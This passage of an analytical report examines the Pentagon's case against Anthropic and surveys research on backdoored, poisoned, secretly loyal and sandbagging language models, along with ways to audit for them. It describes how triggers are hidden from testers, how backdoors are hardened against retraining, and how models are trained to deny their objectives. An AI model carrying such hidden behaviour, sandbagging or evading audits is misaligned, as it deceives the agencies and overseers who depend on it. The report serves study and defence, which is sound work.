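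Whatever the reason for the change, the government's later argument is much stronger than its earlier one. Its lawyers wrote that Anthropic might "surreptitiously alter" a model before delivery to make it follow the company's own views on morality and policy. An isolated network doesn't prevent this, because the customer itself copies the altered model onto the network.

Several other facts support the argument. The Department can't produce the next Claude model itself, and it can't read the weights of the one it receives. Its evaluators can only try a limited number of prompts. Anthropic also routinely shapes its models' behaviour. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that the appeals court's majority noted the company's own admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". The Department could therefore fear sabotage without supposing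 that Anthropic would learn a new technique, because the company could use a familiar one on tasks that the Department considered permissible, without telling it.

A vendor could also cut off a use of its model without malice. Suppose Anthropic's researchers came to believe that a certain kind of targeting was too dangerous for the model, and trained the next version to avoid it. They might regard this as responsible engineering, but for an officer who needed an answer during an operation, the effect would be the same as a shut-off. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the appeals court's majority on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The fear of a shut-off thus survived as a fear that the model would stop because of its training, without anyone outside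 the network sending a command.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, supports the Department. He objects to the operational uncertainty created when a vendor of a mission-critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses". His point applies even if the vendor never acts, because a commander who suspects that a tool may fail has to keep people or another system ready to replace it, and so loses part of the tool's benefit.

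The difficulty for the government is that nearly all of this is true of every vendor. OpenAI, Google and xAI also train their models in private and deliver weights that nobody can read. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other AI model of this kind. The reason for excluding Anthropic in particular has to be that it is more likely than its competitors to corrupt an update. Let p(A) be the probability that Anthropic delivers a corrupted version that passes the Department's tests, p(B) the same probability for the vendor that would replace it, L the loss this would cause, and C the cost of switching. Switching is worthwhile on security grounds only if

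(p(A) − p(B)) × L > C

L may be enormous in war, so a small difference in probability could be enough, but some difference is needed however large L is. The government's evidence for a difference was Anthropic's conduct, mainly its public criticism and its insistence on the two bans. A company that has named the uses it objects to has a more specific motive to restrict them than one that has agreed to everything. But a secretly hostile vendor would lose nothing by signing "all lawful uses".

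Anthropic would also have had trouble aiming such an attack. It can't see the Department's requests, so it doesn't know exactly how officers phrase them or which documents they attach. It does know the general kinds of work, which it says include intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. It could train the model to do any of these badly, but evaluators would probably notice a broad change when they tried realistic prompts. A narrow change would be more likely to pass the tests, but also more likely to miss the operation it was meant for. The main exception is a backdoor that stays inactive until a chosen trigger appears, and the government's later case depends heavily on whether testing can find one.

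The Department can also refuse the next version. It did not dispute that it decides when to deploy future Anthropic models. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar argued at the appeals court's hearing in May 2026 that the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs. Dunbar is right, and being able to refuse makes updates a less urgent threat than a live kill switch would be. This option is more useful the longer an agency can manage with an old model.

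### Freezing a version for a year

Suppose an agency installs a model on an isolated network on 1 January, tests it thoroughly, and accepts no other version until the following January. The vendor releases a new version every three months. An agency that installed every release would replace its model four times in the year.

Assume that each replacement has a 1% chance of containing a harmful change, deliberate or accidental, that the agency's tests miss, and that these chances are independent. The probability of accepting at least one such change is then

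1 − 0.99^4 ≈ 0.039

The freeze avoids this risk of about 4%. The 1% is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real figure. The risk still accumulates with each new version, so an agency that updates often depends more heavily on its tests.

The freeze has other benefits. Test results from January still apply in October, provided the agency also freezes the software and instructions around the model. Staff learn how the model behaves, including which requests it tends to refuse. If the agency and the vendor have a dispute in March, the vendor can't use an update to punish the agency, and a threat to withhold the next version has little force until winter.

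Freezing the model does not remove anything already in its weights, so if the January version contains a backdoor, the backdoor stays. The network's operator can still shut the model down, and a licence can still run out in June.

An agency that runs a model on an isolated network can enforce a freeze itself by not installing anything new. If the vendor hosts the model, the agency has to ask the vendor to keep the old version running, and the vendor could still change the filters or close the account. A freeze on a hosted model therefore depends on the contract and on the vendor's willingness to honour it.

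Freezing a model can greatly limit an agency's capabilities, even over one year. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. News reports in the district court's record indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it around that time, although the government was still defending its designation of Anthropic. Axios reported that agency heads were scrambling to protect their systems from attacks that used Mythos. An agency that had frozen an older model in January would have had to prepare for those attacks without the new one. It might have made an exception for cybersecurity, but then it would have accepted a new file from the vendor when it had the least time to test it.

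Freezing a model also delays repairs. Users and researchers keep finding faults in a model after its release, such as a wording that gets round its safeguards or a type of document that it regularly misreads. If someone discovers a serious fault at a random point in the year and the vendor fixes it in the next version, an agency that installs every quarterly version waits an average of a month and a half for the repair, while an agency that freezes its model for a year waits an average of six months.

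With ordinary software, a customer can often install a small security patch and decline the new features. Ramasamy's account suggests that this isn't possible with Claude, because any repair to the weights arrives as a complete new model, so the agency can't accept the repair without also accepting whatever else has changed. This protects the Department from quiet live edits, but it also means that accepting a repair requires more trust in the vendor than accepting a small patch would.

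An agency can reduce these drawbacks while keeping the model frozen. It can write its own filter to block a kind of prompt that causes trouble, or stop the model from using the tool involved. It can also give the model up-to-date documents to make up for what it didn't learn in training. These measures work around faults without changing the weights, so they suit a known, narrow problem better than a general weakness in the model's reasoning.

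The agency can also test each quarterly version as it arrives and keep the latest approved one in reserve. The old model stays in use, but if a serious fault appears, the agency can switch to the reserve version within days, and switch back if the new version performs poorly. This requires more computers and a permanent team of testers, but it spreads the evaluation over the year. Under a strict freeze, the agency would have to judge a whole year's changes in a single replacement the following January, while the old model was already falling behind.

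## Hidden behaviour trained into the weights

Hidden behaviour is part of the weights, so it remains when a model is delivered to an isolated network. Researchers have planted such behaviour many times in small and medium-sized models. No vendor has been publicly confirmed to have done so in a model supplied to a government.

### What an isolated network still prevents

Isolating a network makes it harder for a backdoor's trigger to get in and for the resulting behaviour to do damage from inside. The backdoor can cause harm only if both happen.

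Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, built models that run commands on a user's computer. When the trigger appeared, the models issued a command to download and run a program from an attacker's server. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied a backdoor that uploaded a file of login credentials. Both commands would fail on a network without internet access, and a log might record the attempts.

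Isolating the network doesn't prevent harm that happens inside it or leaves it through the model's output. A model could write insecure software that the agency later installs elsewhere, omit an item from an intelligence summary, or refuse a task at a bad moment.

The trigger is a harder problem for the attacker, who can't type a password into a network he can't reach. But the trigger may be something that occurs on that network anyway. One trigger Hu and colleagues tested was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which a user's own request could supply. A trigger could also arrive in a document, since intelligence agencies copy foreign material onto classified networks to read it. Even then, the attacker might never learn whether the backdoor had worked, so a backdoor is a much less dependable means of control than a kill switch.

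### Four kinds of hidden behaviour

Banerjee and Aarne separate sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve someone else's interests. They divide subversion into systematic bias, triggered backdoors and secret loyalties. The evidence for these four behaviours varies widely.

Sabotaging a model is technically easy, because adding random noise to its weights makes it perform worse, but ordinary performance tests usually reveal the sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne think deliberate sabotage is unlikely at present and give no example from a deployed model.

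Some deployed models are systematically biased. For example, US government evaluators have measured a slant towards the Chinese Communist Party's positions in DeepSeek's models. This kind of bias is fairly easy to find because it appears whenever someone asks about the subject, although people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Measuring it doesn't show whether the developer intended it or the training data produced it.

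Many research groups have built triggered backdoors in experiments. For deployed models there is a claim about DeepSeek R1, which nobody has independently confirmed.

Secret loyalties have so far appeared only in experiments and in a narrow form. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained versions with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights of Qwen-2.5, an openly available Chinese model. The models were supposed to encourage users with extreme views to act on them, even violently, when doing so would benefit one particular politician, and otherwise to behave like ordinary assistants.

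The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that met these conditions, at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where the user's views did not meet the condition, and in at most 1% where a different politician stood to gain. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained a simple backdoor that responded to a fixed phrase, and it worked every time after 896 training examples. The loyalty took a file of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%, and it was less reliable in conversations that differed from its training data. Flexible hidden behaviour therefore seems harder to plant than a fixed response, at least with this method.

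Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a broader loyalty, in which a model needs no trigger and makes its own plans to advance someone's interests in many situations. This is still conjecture. They thought the models available when they wrote lacked the necessary intelligence and awareness of their situation, but that later models might soon have both.

### Planting behaviour through training data

Someone outside the vendor can try to plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means adding harmful examples to it. Researchers had generally assumed that the attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger models safer because vendors train them on more text.

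Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They gave larger models proportionally more text and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's text. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

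The poison taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured its effect with perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant that the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the poison amounted to

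250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

out of 260 billion, or about 0.00016%. That model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but it needed no more poison.

Banerjee and Aarne think this result suggests that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. That goes beyond the evidence, since the largest commercial models are much bigger than the 13 billion weights tested. Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training.

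Hu and colleagues tested a more harmful behaviour through a complete training process. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which they poisoned 0.1%. They then gave the models clean post-training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Finally, they ran every test prompt 32 times on each model and counted the attack as successful if any response contained the malicious command.

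The file-path trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. A rare string worked on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model. Each prompt had more than one try, and these rates would be lower with only one. Without a trigger, the models issued the command in at most 0.06% of their answers. Poisoning also left general ability unchanged. The largest poisoned models scored 58.5% on standard tests and a clean model scored 58.3%, so a buyer comparing test scores would not have detected the poisoning.

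This attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish attack did. Hu and colleagues equate 0.0005% of their data with 2,500 documents, so 0.1% is about 500,000. With only 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Planting a harmful action therefore seems to take many more documents than the well-known figure of 250. But the attack became more effective as models grew, and Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, though they could not afford to train one large enough to check.

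Employees of Anthropic, the vendor that the Department accuses, helped write both papers, which provide public evidence for the risk that the Department fears. But a vendor would have little need to poison web pages, because it chooses all the training data and can add a behaviour in the last stage, when no later training will weaken it.

### Whether further training removes it

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into language models, including one that made a model write code with security flaws. The backdoors persisted through the standard safety training of the time: training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Souly and colleagues point out that the backdoors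 were more persistent in larger models, but that Hubinger and colleagues had not planted them during the first stage of training.

Later results are more mixed. Zhan and colleagues took coding models whose backdoor worked in 100% of tests and fine-tuned them on harmless programming tasks, as a customer might. The backdoor's success rate fell to 8% for a model with 3 billion weights, 20% for one with 7 billion and 7% for one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each rate comes from 100 tests, so one-point differences are not meaningful.

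Ordinary fine-tuning had removed most of the backdoor without anyone looking for it. But Zhan and colleagues also tested what happens when a supplier expects this and strengthens the backdoor before delivery. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the strengthened backdoor still worked in 74% of tests after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. In the 30-billion-parameter model, it worked in 36% of tests by the end.

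A falling success rate can also be misleading. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a model may still recognise the trigger after it stops carrying out the harmful action. A developer who counts only harmful actions would then overestimate how much the training had removed.

Retraining is therefore an unreliable remedy, though it offers some protection against a careless attacker. A customer that installs a finished model without changing its weights, as Anthropic says the Department does with Claude, doesn't get even that protection.

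### Backdoors protected by cryptography

A better test might still find the backdoors in all these experiments. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some models no practical test can find a backdoor. The paper considers a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into two groups labelled +1 and −1, and uses the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans.

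An honest company returns a classifier h. A dishonest one returns a classifier g and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can turn any input x into a nearly identical input x′ for which

g(x′) = −g(x)

An applicant who paid the company could then get a rejected loan approved by changing a few insignificant digits in the amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell g from h noticeably better than guessing, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

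Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results. The broader one shows that a backdoor can be hidden in any classifier, but only if the customer is limited to submitting inputs and reading the outputs. The method relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Finding an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original would be as hard as forging a signature. The backdoor can also survive further training that adjusts the weights in small steps.

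The other result holds even if the customer has all the weights and the training data. The dishonest company follows the agreed training method exactly, except that it secretly chooses numbers that are supposed to be random. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, those using random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer and random weights. It assumes that two mathematical problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis, have no efficient solution. Nobody has proved this, but specialists consider it plausible.

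Some of the theorem's conditions fit government purchasing well. A vendor controls the training completely, including the random numbers, and no customer has unlimited computing power. But the proof for a customer who holds the weights does not extend to a modern language model, which has many layers, all adjusted during training, and outputs text instead of one of two labels. The signature result is easier to extend, but it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from an inspector who looks inside the model.

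Draguns and colleagues (2024) later built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network that language models use. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports their claim that even a defender who has the weights can't set off the backdoor. The defender might still notice something odd in the weights.

Kaneko also proved that an attacker who can only poison data can't achieve this kind of protection. Suppose the attacker uses m examples, each labelled according to whether it should set off the backdoor, and training turns them into a working rule. A defender who has m similar labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. Its rate of error is at most

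ε₁ × P(trigger) + ε₀ × P(no trigger)

where ε₁ is the share of triggers that fail to set off the backdoor and ε₀ is the share of ordinary inputs that set it off by mistake. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the attacker to teach.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, 8% of triggers failed and 4% of ordinary inputs set off the backdoor. Half of the inputs were triggers, so the attacker's rule had an error rate of 6%, compared with 7% for the defender's reconstruction. When Kaneko used a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

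This offers only limited reassurance about outsiders, because the defender needs examples of the trigger, which an unsuspecting customer won't have. The theorem also doesn't apply to a vendor that writes the weights directly or chooses the random numbers used in training.

### Two claims about DeepSeek

The best-known claim of poisoning in a deployed model concerns DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025. Banerjee and Aarne say that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek trained R1 on it, and that users could then bypass the model's safeguards. They cite an account that Pliny co-wrote.

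If the account is right, one person poisoned a major commercial model without entering the company's systems, and DeepSeek was the victim. The claim is plausible because vendors do train on public code, but it hasn't been established. Confirming it would require showing that the text was in DeepSeek's training data and that a model trained without it responded differently. There are other possible explanations. People often get past AI models' safeguards without poisoning, and a model that can search the web might read the planted text while answering a question, without having trained on it.

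The other claim comes from CrowdStrike, a US security company, which reported in 2025 that a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when a request contained words that are politically sensitive in China. This looks like a triggered backdoor, because certain words lead to weaker code that could help an attacker.

But several causes could produce the pattern CrowdStrike observed in the model's output. DeepSeek's developers may have planted it, or they may have trained the model to follow the official line on these subjects and unintentionally affected its code as well. Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment, which Lamerton and Roger mention as earlier work. The words may also have appeared alongside poor code in the training data.

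Evidence of intent would have to come from somewhere else, such as training examples that pair the sensitive words with insecure code, or instructions to the staff who prepared them. The kind of flaw would also help, because a saboteur would want weaknesses he could find again and exploit, while a side effect would probably produce a mix of ordinary mistakes. A saboteur would also be more likely to choose a trigger that marks a valuable target than words few programmers ever type. None of this rules out intent, but the finding doesn't establish it, and a customer who installed the code would have the same security holes either way.

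### Who could do it, and at what cost

| Possible culprit | Access | Secrecy needed | Likely motive | Cost of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's leadership | All data, weights and training records | Engineers who help must keep quiet; other staff must not notice | Political aims, personal power, or limits that a customer has rejected | Loss of government business and perhaps of the company; prosecution |
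| One insider | Whatever the job allows, possibly post-training data or weights | Can act alone, but must get past colleagues and logs | Ideology, a grievance, or recruitment by a foreign state | Prosecution and civil liability |
| Foreign state | Hacking, a recruited employee, or public data | Its operatives must keep quiet; the vendor must not notice | Espionage, sabotage or military advantage | Diplomatic damage and retaliation |
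| Outsider who poisons data | Public websites and code | Can act alone, but must get past the vendor's filters | A political cause or notoriety | Often low if anonymous; prosecution or retaliation if identified |

Company leaders have the best access but also the most to lose. Banerjee and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions fraud as a precedent for misconduct at the top of a company. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official tests and reduced pollution only during them. This is very close to a triggered backdoor, and the company kept it secret for years. It later agreed to pay up to $14.7 billion to settle US claims over some of the cars. Volkswagen had an obvious commercial reason to cheat, because the software let it sell cars that would otherwise have failed the tests. It is harder to see how an AI company could gain enough from a backdoor in a government's model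 to justify a comparable risk.

Training a model to be poor at a certain task, such as planning one kind of strike, would be less risky for a vendor than training it to respond to a secret phrase. The vendor could hardly call a secret phrase an accident if investigators found it, but it could blame poor planning on an ordinary weakness or overcautious safety training. A vendor that wanted to enforce its own limits secretly would probably choose this method, and proving intent would be very difficult.

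A single employee needs fewer accomplices and may have enough access to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne think vendors probably underestimate the risk from their own staff and so check post-training data less strictly than public data. They also describe recent experiments in which a model acquired a backdoor although neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared in the training data, so a colleague who reviewed the data might see nothing wrong. US law against economic espionage clearly covers an employee acting for a foreign government, but Banerjee and Aarne believe no court has yet tested whether the computer fraud statute covers an employee who subverts a model using access the company provided.

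They rate insiders as moderately likely culprits, but less likely than foreign states. These ratings are judgments, since there are no confirmed cases from which to calculate a frequency. The ranking makes sense because a state can pay for a long operation, recruit the insider it needs, and survive being caught.

An outsider has the least control over what reaches the training data. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter removed 99.9% of poisoned text, and the 250-document result held for a very large model, the attacker would need 1,000 times as much poisoned text, about 287 million tokens. They stress that this would be only 0.00029% of the training data. Publishing the equivalent 250,000 or so documents unnoticed would be a lot for one person but manageable for a state.

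The Department's case against Anthropic concerns the company's leadership, the only culprits in this comparison whom a contract with the vendor could directly deter.

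## Testing a model for hidden behaviour

A vendor that plants hidden behaviour in a model also has to keep the buyer's tests from detecting it. Black-box testing uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so anyone with an account can do it. White-box testing also uses the weights and internal calculations, so the tester needs a copy of the model or help from someone who has one.

### Acceptance testing

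Before an agency puts a model into service, it runs acceptance tests to decide whether the model is good enough for the job. The testers first choose tasks. For a model that will summarise field reports, they might collect 500 old reports, including difficult ones such as bad translations, reports that contradict each other, and reports on subjects the model might refuse to discuss. They run every report through the model with the instructions, tools and settings that staff will use. They may run each report several times because the model's answers vary between runs.

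Graders then compare the new summaries with those of the version already in service, to help them spot changes, and with summaries that analysts wrote, to help them spot faults that both versions share.

The last step is to investigate the differences, many of which are noise. Suppose the old version handles 90% of the 500 reports correctly and the new one 88%. That is a gap of ten reports. If the two versions' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

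√(0.90 × 0.10 / 500 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 500) ≈ 0.02

so a gap of two percentage points could easily be chance. The testers will learn more by reading the failures. Ten extra failures that all concern one country's air defences are more worrying than ten scattered ones, and the testers can write another 200 prompts on air defences to see whether the pattern holds.

Acceptance testing is good at finding a general loss of ability, an open political slant, or frequent refusals, but it can easily miss a triggered backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. Researchers train a small model to answer questions correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer, such as Quito for the capital of Peru. In some training examples, they put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and change the correct answer to whatever the user suggested. If the backdoor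 works, the model follows almost every wrong suggestion when the phrase is present. Without the phrase, its accuracy stays at about 88%, so an agency that measured accuracy would see nothing unusual.

### How many prompts it takes

Suppose a trigger turns up in a share p of test prompts, always works, and produces behaviour that the testers always notice. The probability that n independent prompts all miss it is

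(1 − p)^n

If each test prompt has probability p of containing the trigger, testers need about 3/p prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. If p is 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 prompts. A computer can easily run that many, but a person who spent two minutes on each answer would need 1,000 hours to read them, so most of the grading has to be automatic.

Testers usually need more prompts than this. If the trigger works only 70% of the time and graders recognise the bad answer only half the time, the share of prompts that expose the behaviour falls to 0.35 in 10,000, and testers need about 86,000 prompts. Graders could easily miss insecure code or an item left out of a summary.

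An attacker can also make a backdoor activate only when two conditions are met. Banerjee and Aarne describe one that needs both a particular company's name and signs of an American codebase, so that it stays inactive during the developer's own tests. If each condition occurs independently in 1 prompt in 1,000, both occur together in 1 in a million, and testers need about 3 million prompts to have a good chance of triggering the backdoor.

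With a password, random testing is hopeless. A string of eight letters and digits, counting capitals separately, has

62^8 ≈ 2 × 10^14

possible values. At 1,000 prompts a second, trying them all would take about 7,000 years.

Real backdoors can be less exact than this. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In the study's smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. Other models needed a closer match, and an attacker can train a model not to respond to near matches.

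The testers can also improve their odds by choosing prompts an attacker would care about. They can try the agency's file paths, document headings and unit names, and set the date in the instructions to next year. This raises p for triggers that appear in the agency's normal work, but it doesn't help with a secret password that a spy later inserts into a document.

### Searching inside the model

A tester with access to the model's weights can have a computer search for dangerous inputs. In a gradient search, the tester picks an output to look for, such as agreement to a harmful request, and starts from an arbitrary string. The computer estimates how much a change to each token would raise the probability of that output, tries the most promising changes, keeps the best one and repeats. The method resembles training, except that it changes the input instead of the weights.

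Another method uses the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates for each token. A linear probe is a small formula that turns a list of activations h into a single score:

score = a · h + b

Researchers record the activations for two kinds of prompt, such as honest and deceptive ones, and choose a and b so that the score is high for one kind and low for the other. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes on models with planted backdoors reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a probe scores a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The probes worked even when researchers fitted them to general examples that didn't contain the trigger. The result may not hold for other model families or for backdoors trained to evade the probe.

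A probe also has nothing to detect until the trigger appears, so an acceptance tester still has to find the trigger. A probe may be more useful as an alarm while the model is in service.

Probes can miss a backdoor even when the trigger is present. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model with 8 billion weights whose developers had planted a harmless trigger, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. Probes for language still classified the text as English well into the later layers, because the trigger's signal travelled through the network in a form that the probes did not measure.

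Sparse autoencoders are an interpretability tool that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers work out what each feature represents by looking at the text that activates it. In models with 1 and 8 billion weights, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found features that separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. However, the researchers already knew the triggers. They showed that the activations contain the information, which is easier than finding it without knowing where to look.

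A tester who has two versions of a model can subtract one set of weights from the other. If the versions differ only by a short round of fine-tuning, the changes in the weights may indicate what the fine-tuning taught the model. Vendors' new releases are harder to check this way, because longer retraining can change nearly every weight for many legitimate reasons.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare activations instead. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it on around 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and calculate, for each prompt x,

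score(x) = Σ over layers of ‖h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

The reference model has learned to imitate the suspect model's ordinary calculations but was not trained on the trigger, so the score should jump wherever the suspect model does something unusual. The score also rises for prompts similar in meaning to the trigger, which helps a tester who can't guess the trigger itself. One test model, with 7 billion weights, quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. On one version of the measure, prompts that came close to the trigger scored 3.7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and actual triggers scored 204 above.

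Haselhorst and colleagues used the scores to rank 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they were. For the eight models with backdoors, the ten highest-ranked groups scored between 0.30 and 0.74, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scored 0.01 to 0.02. The ranking is a promising way to decide which prompts to investigate, but it doesn't establish whether a model has a backdoor. The researchers had also added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. The method would probably be harder to use on a leading commercial model, because the auditor would need a clean public model able to imitate it.

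### Audits with a known answer

To test how well these methods work, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask other people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from its training process in ways its developers would not have wanted, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Lamerton and Roger note that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, but asking the model about it did not work.

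Three successes out of four is encouraging, but the teams all investigated the same model, and it did have a hidden behaviour. A government evaluator would usually be examining a model that probably has none, and has to avoid wrongly accusing the vendor.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether investigators could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its true ability, without wrongly accusing models that were not doing it. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team trained five models with 70 billion weights each. Two performed worse on chosen tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but were given odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

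The investigating team had 160 person-hours to examine five models, two of which were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). It could question the models and study their activations, but could not train them. The team caught one sandbagging model, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked natural. Probes correctly flagged one of them but also reacted to the harmless models' odd habits.

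The team then had another 80 person-hours and could now train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the right test restored the hidden ability of both sandbagging models. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

This experiment comes closest to the case of a vendor secretly training its model to do badly at a task the vendor disapproves of. It suggests that an agency with the model's weights might recover the missing ability without proving that someone had hidden it. But the agency would have to suspect the right task, because training on other tasks did not restore the ability. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with a planted password may be easier to fix than one that underperforms for some other reason. The experiment involved only one team and a few models,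 so it can't provide a general detection rate.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They planted each of 14 behaviours in a model with 70 billion weights, using four combinations of training methods, which made 56 models. The behaviours included flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

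The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, then made the target model finish an answer the tool had started, write the user's side of the conversation, or continue plain text. When the models that favoured Anthropic's researchers had to write the user's messages, they wrote as users who worked at Anthropic. From this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, although it rarely did so through chat.

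White-box tools made the agent more successful with some models and less successful with others. One tool, which pushed the activations towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because it made models admit to faults they didn't have. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession.

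These rates are optimistic for a buyer because the agent had ten guesses, every model had a planted behaviour, and the experiment did not measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a clean model. Sheshadri and colleagues add that brief, narrow training leaves traces that may make their models easier to audit than a model whose behaviour developed more diffusely. But the agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better.

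Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits detected a narrow secret loyalty only when the auditors already knew whom it favoured, and seldom even then.

### Backdoor scanners

A scanner is a more specialised tool that looks for a trigger automatically. The one built by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft relies on models memorising parts of their training data, and they seem to memorise poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it, and lets the model continue the text. It repeats this with 510 combinations of settings. The output often includes pieces of the poisoned examples, with the trigger in them.

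The scanner then collects strings that recur in this output and tests each one for three signs of a real trigger. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its answer becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from its normal one. Finally, the scanner adds the ten most suspicious strings to ordinary prompts and measures how much the answers change.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the method on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that had learned to repeat a fixed insult, and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But with only 13 models, even a method with a true false-alarm rate of 21% would have a 5% chance of raising none, since 0.79^13 ≈ 0.05.

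The scanner depends on the model revealing the poisoned examples it was trained on. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its training examples. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. The company also says the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that the customer reaches only through a vendor's service.

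In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection of about 800 backdoored models, each with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed that the auditor had the weights and knew which bad behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison. Gradient search never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, it found strings that would make the model misbehave even without the backdoor, like those people use to get past a model's safeguards.

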